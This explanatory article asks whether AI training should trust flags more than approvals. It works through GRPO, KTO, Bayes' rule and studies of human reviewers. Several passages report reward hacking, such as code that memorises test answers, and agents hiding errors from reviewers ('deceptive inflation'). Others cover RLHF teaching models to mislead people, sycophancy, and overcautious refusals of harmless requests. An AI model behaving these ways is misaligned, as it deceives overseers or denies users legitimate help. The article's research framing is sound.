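# Should AI training trust disapproval more than approval?

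## What does it mean to trust flags more than approvals?

Developers train AI language models partly on verdicts. The model produces an output, an overseer judges it, and training makes similar outputs more or less likely. The overseer may be a paid reviewer, a user with a thumbs-up button, a program that runs tests, or a second model. A flag is a verdict that an output is bad. An approval is a verdict that an output is acceptable, or the absence of a flag after a check. Standard training methods treat both kinds of verdict as accurate. Some researchers think this is a mistake and that training should rely more on flags than on approvals.

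*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a programming example in which a model has to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number (the sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, ..., where each number is the sum of the two before it). Three tests check that the function returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1, and 55 for input 10. If a program returns 1 for input 0, it fails the first test, which proves it has a bug, provided the test itself is correct. But a program that stores only the right answers for the three tested inputs and returns 0 for everything else would pass every test, even though it is useless for any other input.

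The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out in 1972 that testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes an exception. If a function accepts only a finite set of inputs, running all of them proves it correct. An overseer reviewing a legal summary or a long program has no such complete list of cases to check.

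In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) call this situation "one-sided verifiability". A rejection is strong evidence of failure, while an acceptance means only that the check found nothing wrong. They apply the idea to code tests, rules about an answer's format or content, and language models that search an answer for errors.

### How verdicts become training signals

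Researchers call the model being trained the policy. They treat it as a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Training changes those probabilities, and the effect of a verdict depends on the training method.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from comparisons. A reviewer sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r, so that the probability of a reviewer preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

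P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy towards answers with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting far from the model it started as. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding ten points to every answer would change nothing, and the reward model has no built-in line between good and bad. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often just better than its rival, and both may be wrong. A comparison therefore contains neither a flag nor an approval in the strict sense. Anyone who wants to trust one more than the other needs absolute judgements from somewhere.

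Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons produce labels for single answers. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to train on such labels without paired answers or a separate reward model. The method computes how much likelier each labelled answer has become since training began, as the logarithm of its current probability divided by its original one. It compares that figure with a reference point that tracks how far the model has drifted overall. Training then pushes the figure up for a thumbs-up and down for a thumbs-down, and the push weakens when the figure is far from the reference point in either direction. Binary Classifier Optimization, which *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) discusses alongside KTO, uses the same log-ratio as the score of a classifier trained to separate thumbs-up answers from thumbs-down ones.

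When only comparisons are available, Ethayarajh and colleagues count every winner as desirable and every loser as undesirable. They call this assumption naive, and it matters here because it treats an output that was only judged better than another as if it had been approved.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checker, called a verifier, which typically gives a reward of 1 to an answer it accepts and 0 to one it rejects. A widely used algorithm for this setting is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, the verifier scores each, and every answer receives an "advantage":

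A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If two answers in a group of eight pass, the mean reward is 0.25, so each passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing answer about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If all eight answers to a hard prompt are wrong but the verifier accepts one, that answer gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so the largest advantage in the group reinforces a wrong answer.

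### Counting the mistakes

An overseer can make two kinds of mistakes. The mistaken approval rate, a, is the share of bad outputs that the overseer approves. The catch rate is therefore 1 − a. The mistaken flag rate, f, is the share of good outputs that the overseer flags. The share of all judged outputs that are bad, b, measures the policy's work rather than the overseer's.

A hypothetical overseer judges 1,000 outputs, of which 400 are bad (b = 0.4). It approves half of the bad outputs (a = 0.5) and flags one in twenty of the good ones (f = 0.05).

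| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Good outputs | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Of the 230 flags, 200 are right, or 87 percent. Of the 770 approvals, 570 are right, or 74 percent. Xu and colleagues call a verifier one-sided when the share of bad outputs is high among those it rejects (here 87 percent) and still too large to ignore among those it accepts (here 26 percent). Both shares change with b, so an overseer can look more or less one-sided as the policy improves, even if the overseer's habits never change.

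Youden's index, J = 1 − a − f, measures how informative a verdict is. A perfect overseer has a J of 1, and one that tosses a coin or approves everything has a J of 0. If J is negative, the overseer approves bad outputs more often than good ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, explains why J matters in RLVR. With rewards of 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, the average reward is 1 − f for a good output and a for a bad one. In the invented case these are 0.95 and 0.50, and the gap of 0.45 is J. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only the gap affects learning, and the learning signal is J times what a perfect verifier would give. Dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor. The derivation assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is good or bad.

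J can't show which verdict deserves more trust, because it weights both rates equally. If the rates were swapped, so that a = 0.05 and f = 0.5, J would still be 0.45. But on the same 1,000 outputs, this stricter overseer's approvals would be right 94 percent of the time and its flags only 56 percent, so trusting its flags more would be the wrong policy.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

"Positive" has opposite meanings in research on verifiers and on detectors. For verifiers, it means accepted, so Gupta and Joshi use "false positive" for a wrong answer that earns a reward. For detectors, it means that the alarm went off. Backslash Security, a software security company, follows this second usage when it describes a classifier that screens the actions of Anthropic's coding agent. Its "false positive rate" measures how often the classifier blocked legitimate work. Resilient Cyber's *the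 human in the loop illusion* likewise uses "false negative" for a dangerous action that the same system let through.

| What happened | Plain name | Papers on verifiers | Papers on detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer approves a bad output | Mistaken approval | False positive | False negative |
| Overseer flags a good output | Mistaken flag | False negative | False positive |

The catch rate, too, has different names: it is called the "true negative rate" when "positive" means accepted and the "true positive rate" when "positive" means an alarm.

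### Four practices under one name

"One-sided trust" means treating flags as true and approvals as uncertain. The phrase can cover four different things, which protect against different mistakes.

The mildest way to trust flags more is to give them more weight in training. KTO has one weight for desirable answers and another for undesirable ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the idea with loss aversion, people's tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains, so a thumbs-down should move the model more than a thumbs-up. But both weights are 1 by default. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise giving the desirable examples, taken together, between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of the undesirable ones. They suggest giving the undesirable examples more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic language, where avoiding bad outputs matters most. Even with extra weight on flags,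 training still makes a bad answer more likely if the overseer approved it by mistake, though the approval has less effect relative to a flag.

Treating approvals as unlabeled goes further. The learner still uses the approved outputs but no longer treats them as known to be good. Positive-unlabeled learning is the branch of statistics for data like this, with confirmed examples of one class and a pool that mixes both. (Confusingly, the confirmed "positives" here would be the flagged outputs.) In the table above, such a learner would treat the 770 approved outputs as a mixture and be designed to account for the 200 bad ones, without labels showing which they are.

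A learner can also use flags alone, making flagged answers less likely without directly reinforcing any others. Xu and colleagues do this in the method named in their paper's title. Approvals still play a small part, since the share of approved answers in a group sets how strongly training suppresses the flagged ones. A group with no approved answers has no effect. This is because suppressing an answer shifts probability to other answers without controlling which ones, and a group of failures gives no evidence that the policy can produce anything better.

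Finally, one flag is enough to reject an output. This rule applies before training starts, when several checks are combined into one verdict. Code training often works this way. In the common scheme that Lambert describes, one failed test reduces the reward to 0 however many others pass, though some developers give partial credit. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses a softer version to evaluate models, not to train them. Fourteen language models judge each output, and four of them are enough to reject it by "minority veto".

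A veto changes the error rates themselves. Suppose ten checks each have a = 0.5 and f = 0.05, and err independently. A bad output passes all ten with probability 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand, while a good output draws at least one flag with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Real checks share blind spots, so the gain would be smaller. Unlike the other three practices, a veto makes the remaining approvals more reliable, so a developer who uses one might reasonably trust those approvals in full.

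### Two dangers that pull against each other

Trusting approvals too much rewards hidden flaws, and how much harm this does depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Among outputs of the same true quality, random errors are unrelated to the outputs' features, so the policy cannot learn to produce them. A systematic error recurs whenever some feature, such as a format or a keyword, appears. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic mistaken approval "exploitable" when the policy can produce the triggering feature often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, if the policy ever writes the Fibonacci program with three memorised answers, the program passes the tests and is rewarded, the next round of training makes such programs more likely, and the pass rate rises while the programs get no better.

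Trusting flags too much teaches a model to be overcautious, refusing or hedging on requests that deserve an answer. Lambert recalls chat models from 2023 that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, a routine way of stopping a program, apparently because of the word "kill". He attributes such refusals to data guidelines and deployment settings as well as to training. Trusting flags more than approvals could produce the same behaviour. Suppose reviewers wrongly flag a few harmless answers that contain the word. A learner that takes every flag as true will make those answers less likely, and refusing becomes the safer output because a reviewer looking only for harm has no reason to flag a refusal.

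Reducing one danger tends to worsen the other. A stricter overseer approves fewer bad outputs, which lowers a, but usually flags more good ones, which raises f. Discounting approvals involves a similar tradeoff. It weakens the reinforcement of memorised Fibonacci answers, but it also weakens the evidence from all the approved answers about killing processes, which could have taught the model that the word "killing" was harmless.

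## When is a flag better evidence than an approval?

The usual argument for trusting flags is logical. As Dijkstra said of software, a test can reveal a bug but cannot rule bugs out. *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959) describes the testing of scientific theories in the same way. Scientists deduce predictions from a theory and compare them with experiments. A failed prediction refutes the theory, while a successful one supports it only temporarily, since a later test may overturn it.

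A flag is better evidence than an approval when an output must meet several conditions at once, because failing any one of them makes the output bad. Suppose a summary of a contract must name the right parties, give the right dates and include every obligation. A reviewer who finds a wrong date knows the summary is bad and can stop reading, but one who finds the dates correct still knows little about the parties or the obligations.

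A flag is better evidence than an approval on only some tasks. If a model has to find a factor of 8,051 and answers 83, a single division shows whether the answer is right, so a flag and an approval are equally reliable. If it has to find an input that crashes a program, an approval is better evidence, because a crash proves that the input works, while a run without a crash may only mean that the bug is intermittent.

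Popper wrote that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", because a defender can always question the experiment or argue that the conflict is only apparent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that one genuine counterexample is enough to refute a general law, but that in practice bias or measurement error can produce a counterexample that is not genuine. Flags have the same weakness, so a flag is decisive only if the condition the output failed really is necessary and the overseer checked it correctly.

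Popper also gave passed tests some credit. He called a theory "corroborated" if it had survived severe tests, meaning ones it could well have failed. An approval is likewise stronger evidence when the check would have caught most flaws, that is, when the mistaken approval rate, a, is low.

### Cheng's argument for prohibitions

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a position paper with no new experiments, Cheng (2026) argues that what people prohibit has a simpler structure than what they prefer. Whether one answer is better than another depends on who is asking, what they already know, and how qualities such as detail, tone and accuracy trade off against each other. Cheng argues that no finite set of comparisons can capture all this, so models trained on comparisons learn surface features that go with high ratings, such as agreeing with the user. Cheng considers prohibitions simpler because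 each one either applies or doesn't, an overseer can check it without considering any other rule, and it stays the same across contexts.

Cheng then argues that each new prohibition can only shrink the set of permitted answers, and that after enough of them, almost any remaining answer should be acceptable because the model already writes competently. Cheng therefore wants developers to ask reviewers what is wrong with an answer rather than which of two answers is better. Cheng concedes that this approach may not work for helpfulness, creativity and tone, and reserves preference learning for them.

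Some of the supporting examples are weaker than they look. Cheng cites KTO because it weights losses more heavily than gains, but its two weights are equal by default. Cheng also presents Anthropic's Constitutional AI as built mainly on prohibitions. In this method, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of written principles. But its reinforcement learning stage also uses comparisons, in which a model picks the better of two answers.

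The convergence claim is right that the permitted set shrinks, but the answers left in it need not be good. A model asked for 17 × 24 can give infinitely many wrong answers. A reviewer who flags 398 removes one of them, and a thousand more flags on single numbers would still leave infinitely many, whereas one approval of 408 identifies the correct answer. Cheng would reply that pretraining has already made most wrong answers unlikely, so a few flags may be enough. That works only if the model already gives the right answer a reasonable probability.

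Another problem is that a useless refusal can satisfy a long list of prohibitions. A developer could add a rule against unhelpful refusals, but for some requests the model can't obey both that rule and the prohibitions.

Such conflicts already occur in published rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated hundreds of thousands of requests that force a choice between two values. They had three language models judge answers from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. The Spec tells models to assume good intentions and also restricts dangerous content, so when a risky request could have a legitimate research purpose, answering breaks one rule and refusing breaks the other. A majority of the judges found fault with all five answers on 9.7 percent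 of the requests where the answers differed most, and on 0.7 percent of those where they differed least. A reviewer enforcing the Spec has to flag violations of both rules, even though Cheng could object that "assume good intentions" is a positive duty and not a prohibition.

The judges also disagreed about what counted as a violation. Of 5,000 answers, one judge flagged 48.1 percent, and the other two flagged 35.5 and 36.5 percent. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one. One judge approved the answer because it contained no false statements, while another flagged it as inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories. Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to be difficult,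 so judges would probably agree more often on ordinary outputs.

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, studied a wider range of rules, extracting 1,003 obligations from eleven documents that included AI developers' specifications, financial regulations and AI transparency laws. A panel of three language models decided which obligations an AI assistant could keep or break in a single response or tool call. By majority vote, only 48.8 percent qualified. The share was 68 percent for developers' specifications and 25.4 percent for financial conduct rules. Many of the excluded obligations bind companies rather than models, so the figure does not mean that overseers cannot check half of all harms. The choice of judge is a more direct problem for Cheng. Changing the judge moved one model's compliance score by up to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the ranking of the models stayed the same.

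Cheng's description fits logical contradictions, format errors and many factual mistakes. It fits judgements of harm much less well, because whether an answer is harmful may depend on who uses it.

### When the condition isn't necessary

A program that runs its tests perfectly can still flag good work if the tests check for something the task never required. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming tasks with hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or the task description for 59.4 percent of these tasks.

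One of these tasks concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description. A programmer who fixes the problem but gives the function another name fails every test that depends on the import. In another task, the description covers one bug in a mathematics library and the tests cover three, so a model can fix the described bug and still fail.

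OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4 percent is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. Faulty tests can also be too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of another benchmark, describes overly strict tests that reject correct programs and tests with such low coverage that incomplete fixes pass. An overseer that runs tests can therefore err in either direction, depending on the tests it runs.

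### What Bayes' rule adds

Once flags can be mistaken, logic alone cannot show which verdict is more reliable. The answer also depends on how common bad outputs are. Bayes' rule combines the share of bad outputs, b, with the overseer's two error rates, a and f:

P(bad, given a flag) = b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + (1 − b)f]

P(good, given an approval) = (1 − b)(1 − f) / [(1 − b)(1 − f) + ba]

Take an overseer that approves 40 percent of bad outputs (a = 0.4) and flags 5 percent of good ones (f = 0.05).

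| Share of bad outputs (b) | Chance that a flag is right | Chance that an approval is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 97% | 50% |
| 50% | 92% | 70% |
| 31% | 84% | 84% |
| 10% | 57% | 96% |
| 1% | 11% | 99.6% |

The overseer is the same in every row. In the last row, 100 of every 10,000 outputs would be bad, and the overseer would flag 60 of them. It would also flag 495 of the 9,900 good outputs, so 495 of its 555 flags would be mistaken.

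The two verdicts are equally reliable at a certain value of b, which is easiest to find using odds. The odds that an output is bad are b/(1 − b), the chance that it is bad divided by the chance that it is good. A flag multiplies these odds by (1 − a)/f, which here is 0.6/0.05 = 12. An approval multiplies the opposite odds, that the output is good, by (1 − f)/a, or about 2.4. The verdicts are equally reliable when the resulting odds are equal:

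[b/(1 − b)] × (1 − a)/f = [(1 − b)/b] × (1 − f)/a

Solving for the odds gives

b/(1 − b) = √[f(1 − f) / (a(1 − a))]

With these error rates, the square root is about 0.445, so b is about 31 percent. A flag is more likely to be right than an approval if the share of bad outputs is above that level, and less likely if it is below. If f is zero, which is a premise of the argument from logic, the crossover is also at zero, and flags are more reliable whenever any outputs are bad.

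"Better evidence" can also mean evidence that changes the odds more. In this example, whatever the value of b, a flag multiplies the odds of a flaw by 12, while an approval multiplies the odds that the output is good by only 2.4. When 1 percent of outputs are bad, an approval raises the chance that the output is good from 99 to 99.6 percent. A flag raises the chance of a flaw from 1 to 11 percent, so it is much more informative even though it is probably wrong.

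When J is positive, a flag has a larger multiplier than an approval exactly when a is greater than f. With a severe check, the approval can have the larger multiplier. For example, if a = 0.01 and f = 0.05, an approval multiplies the odds by 95 and a flag by about 20. But one-sided trust treats each flag as true, so it needs flags that are likely to be right, which a large multiplier alone does not guarantee.

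b also varies between prompts. Flags from the overseer in the table would be right 99 percent of the time on hard mathematics problems where the policy fails nine times in ten, but 11 percent of the time on easy prompts where the policy fails once in a hundred. A developer might therefore trust flags on the hard prompts and doubt them on the easy ones, even within one training run.

Measuring an overseer on one set of outputs and using it on another is risky for the same reason. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another. Suppose a developer tests the overseer on adversarial prompts, where half the outputs are bad, and finds that 92 percent of its flags are right, or odds of about 12 to 1. In ordinary use, where 1 percent of outputs are bad, those odds become 12 × 1/99, or about 0.12, so again only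 11 percent of its flags are right.

The formula assumes that training changes how common good and bad outputs are, but not what kinds of good and bad outputs the policy produces. Training may break this assumption. If the policy stops making the obvious mistakes first, the remaining ones are harder to catch. If a rose from 0.4 to 0.8 by the time b fell to 10 percent, a flag would be right only 31 percent of the time instead of 57 percent.

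### Flags on strong models

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured a closely related effect in image recognition. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 photographs, each with a label naming an object. The label serves as the overseer, since a scoring program flags any answer that differs from it. Human relabelling later showed that 11.1 percent of the labels were wrong. Among the photographs where one standard classifier's answer was flagged, 28 percent had a wrong label. This rose to 61 percent among the 1,892 photographs where the answers of all 66 classifiers in the main group were flagged.

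Good classifiers seldom all fail on a correctly labelled photograph, but a wrong label can make every one of them fail. Guo's figures imply that all 66 classifiers failed on about a fifth of the mislabelled photographs, compared with fewer than 2 percent of the correctly labelled ones. When a label is wrong, the classifiers can be wrong too, but for 71 percent of the 1,892 photographs, at least one had named an object that the relabellers also found in the picture. Repeated flags are not always independent evidence, because a single wrong label can produce all 66.

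In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found something similar in fifteen older benchmarks, most of them for language tasks that leading models had nearly mastered. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question on which at least one model was marked wrong. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the apparent failures came from wrong answer keys or badly written questions.

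The rest of the flags pointed to real failures. One question described someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asked what "it" referred to. Most of the models tested, including OpenAI's o3-mini, got this wrong. A developer who dismissed every flag because most were mistaken would have missed this failure.

### Believing a flag and acting on it

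A flag can be worth acting on even when it is probably wrong. Elkan gives the example of a bank that declines a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost much more than declining a legitimate one.

The same reasoning applies to blocking an output. Take a user who receives no answer as the starting point, and suppose that a good answer is worth 1 and a bad one costs 20. Missing a flaw then costs 20 times as much as a mistaken flag, which only loses the user a good answer. If p is the chance that the output is bad, the expected value of releasing it is

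(1 − p) − 20p = 1 − 21p

Releasing an output has negative expected value when p, its chance of being bad, is greater than 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. When 1 percent of all outputs are bad, a flagged output has an 11 percent chance of being bad, so the developer should block it, even though about 89 percent of blocked outputs will be fine. An approved output has a 0.4 percent chance of being bad, so the developer should release it.

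Under these assumptions, the overseer's verdict affects the release decision only when between about 0.4 and 10.6 percent of outputs are bad. Below that range, even flagged outputs are worth releasing. Above it, even approved outputs aren't worth releasing, and the developer needs a better model or a better overseer.

An 11 percent chance of a flaw does not justify labelling an output bad in training data, because the label would be wrong 89 percent of the time. The decision to block an output is different because it also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Elkan recommends keeping the two separate by training a classifier on the data as given, using it to estimate probabilities, and considering the harm of mistakes only when making a decision. That advice concerned two older kinds of classifier, Bayesian methods and decision trees, and did not address unreliable labels.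 Applied to flags, it suggests recording a probability of about 0.11 for each flagged output and 0.004 for each approved one. If the developer's estimate of the harms changes, they can move the threshold for blocking without relabelling the data.

Training a policy makes the separation harder, because making a flagged answer less likely is itself an action. A mistaken training signal can also affect the model's answers to many later prompts, whereas a mistaken block affects one answer. If a developer judged a missed flaw only twice as harmful as a mistaken flag during training, the threshold would rise from 1/21 to 1/3. A flag from the overseer in the table would reach that threshold only if more than 4 percent of outputs were bad.

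Mistaken flags can lead training in the wrong direction if they have something in common. If the errors are random, good outputs still earn a higher average reward than bad ones, however rare the bad ones are. In the earlier example, the difference is J = 0.55. If the errors are systematic, the rarity of bad outputs matters a lot. Suppose all 495 mistaken flags in that example fell on answers that mentioned drug doses, and the 60 correct flags fell on various dangerous errors. The policy could then avoid 89 percent of its flags by never mentioning a dose, without correcting any of the dangerous errors.

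## In which direction do human reviewers err?

Comparing the reliability of flags and approvals requires both error rates, but studies of human reviewers measure mistaken approvals far more often than mistaken flags. They find that people approve a large share of bad work, especially when they review quickly or face many similar requests. The more limited evidence on mistaken flags suggests that people also reject a lot of correct work, particularly when it is unwelcome or poorly explained.

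### Permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes programs and runs commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people judge these requests.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

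Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected the dangerous command. The other 86.4 percent mistakenly approved it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness may explain the fall, but so may experience, since someone who has seen 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect another.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks and proxy measures, a weakness this experiment shares. Having no files of their own to lose may have made the testers careless, though knowing about the evaluation may also have made them more careful than usual.

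Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the alternative, an "auto mode" that replaces most permission prompts with an automated classifier. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic conceded in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that the classifier was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action.

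The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or 5 percent, compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked, or 15 percent. Letting either the testers or the classifier veto a command would have raised the catch rate only slightly, from 89.0 percent with the classifier alone to 89.6 percent.

The experiment did not measure how often testers rejected harmless commands, but usage data allows a rough estimate. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and so reject 3 percent. If 100 of every 10,000 commands are dangerous and users catch 13.6 percent of those, as the testers did, then about 14 of the 300 rejections would stop a dangerous command. The other 286 would block harmless ones, for a mistaken flag rate of about 3 percent. A command would have a 1 percent chance of being dangerous before review, 0.9 percent if approved and 4.5 percent if rejected.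 Approval would therefore provide almost no evidence of safety. Rejection would be more informative, though most rejected commands would still be harmless. Many of the 286 rejections might not be mistakes from the user's point of view, since people also reject harmless commands when they want the agent to do something else.

When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single commands. That seems plausible, because plans come up less often and mistakes in them affect everything that follows. The rejection rate doesn't show that the rejections are right, since a user may turn down a sound plan out of preference. But the gap between 3 and 39 percent is a good reason not to apply one pair of error rates to everything a person reviews. A developer who trains on verdicts about both plans and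 commands should estimate a and f separately for each.

### Flaws the reviewer cannot see

Even an attentive reviewer will approve bad work if they can't see the flaw. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed RLHF in which the reviewer sees only part of what happened. In their main example, an agent has to install software and the reviewer reads only the log. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the agent may not have attempted it, or may have tried, failed and hidden the error. The reviewer scores the log by averaging the value of these possibilities, weighted by how likely each seems.

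Some invented values show how human review can reward concealment. Suppose a skipped installation is worth 0, a failed one with a visible error −5, and a failed one with a hidden error −6, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. If the reviewer thinks there is a probability p that an empty log hides a failure rather than a skipped installation, the empty log scores −6p, while the visible error scores −5. After a failure, hiding the error therefore earns a better score whenever p is below 5/6, even though it leaves the user worse off.

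Suspicion causes a different problem. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the installer prints nothing when it succeeds. A reviewer who suspects that silence means a skipped step will score a good installation low, in effect flagging it by mistake. Training then favours an agent that produces a long, detailed log the user would rather not see. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification", and they call the hiding of errors "deceptive inflation".

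They prove that at least one of the two must occur if the policy that looks best to the reviewer is not the policy that is best, provided that the same events always produce the same observations. For any policy,

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

The best-looking policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so the gap between apparent and true value is larger. The reviewer must therefore be overestimating more, underestimating less, or both.

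The same arithmetic applies to simple approve-or-disapprove verdicts. If training raises the approval rate while the share of bad outputs stays the same, reviewers must be approving a larger share of the bad outputs, rejecting a smaller share of the good ones, or both. Lang and colleagues tested their examples on a simulated reviewer in tiny environments, so their work shows how such errors arise but not how often real reviewers make them.

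### Does training make reviewers less accurate?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in people. The researchers used RLHF to train small language models on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem. The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training. The readers could consult the passage and had three minutes per question. The students could run their own tests and had ten minutes.

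Wen and colleagues tried two reward models on the reading task. One was trained on human judgements of answers to similar questions, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

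| Task and reward | Mistaken approval rate, before → after | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, the mistaken approval rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on programming. Reviewers approved more outputs in all three cases, although the outputs were barely more correct. The trained reading models argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so reviewers had to rely more on their own tests. One of its programs passed all four of a reviewer's tests but only 26.8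 percent of the benchmark's, much like the Fibonacci program with three memorised answers.

For a time, this was the most direct evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead reviewers. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, then examined the code and found serious problems in the training. The code cut off each story after a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), although the passages averaged about 5,000. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check the shortened stories, it judged that 86 to 88 percent of examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could judge arguments only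 by how they sounded.

Fluri and colleagues reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 percent in the original set-up. The rerun also used a newer language model and made it reason before answering. When they kept those changes but withheld the full story from both models, accuracy stayed near chance. However, the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. So the missing text explains much of the failure to learn but may not fully explain the original result.

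The critique does not undermine all of the evidence. Fluri and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, and they accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They did find that the code for the programming task had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that reviewers found hard to read. The figures from before RLHF are still useful as measurements of people. Reviewers with the passage in front of them approved more than 40 percent of the wrong answers. It is uncertain how much a well-built RLHF process would raise that share.

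### Answers people want to hear

Reviewers may also approve a bad answer because it agrees with them or with the user. Researchers call a model's tendency to produce such answers sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. They used a language model to describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer was chosen. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

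Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest two reasons for raters' preference for agreement. A rater may find agreement more supportive or polite, even without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same mistaken belief and think the agreeing answer is correct. They conjecture that if the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

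They also show how training can turn a modest bias into a large one. In an idealised version of RLHF, the trained policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(βr)

where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose a model originally agrees with a user's mistake 20 percent of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. With β = 1, the model agrees 40 percent of the time, and with β = 2, 65 percent.

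Whether the reward favours agreement depends on both how often and how strongly raters prefer it. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correction. If agreeing answers win 60 percent of the time against nine-tenths of the corrections, but only 1 percent of the time against the rest, which are exceptionally clear, the average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. The corrections then earn the higher average reward, even though raters prefer agreement more often.

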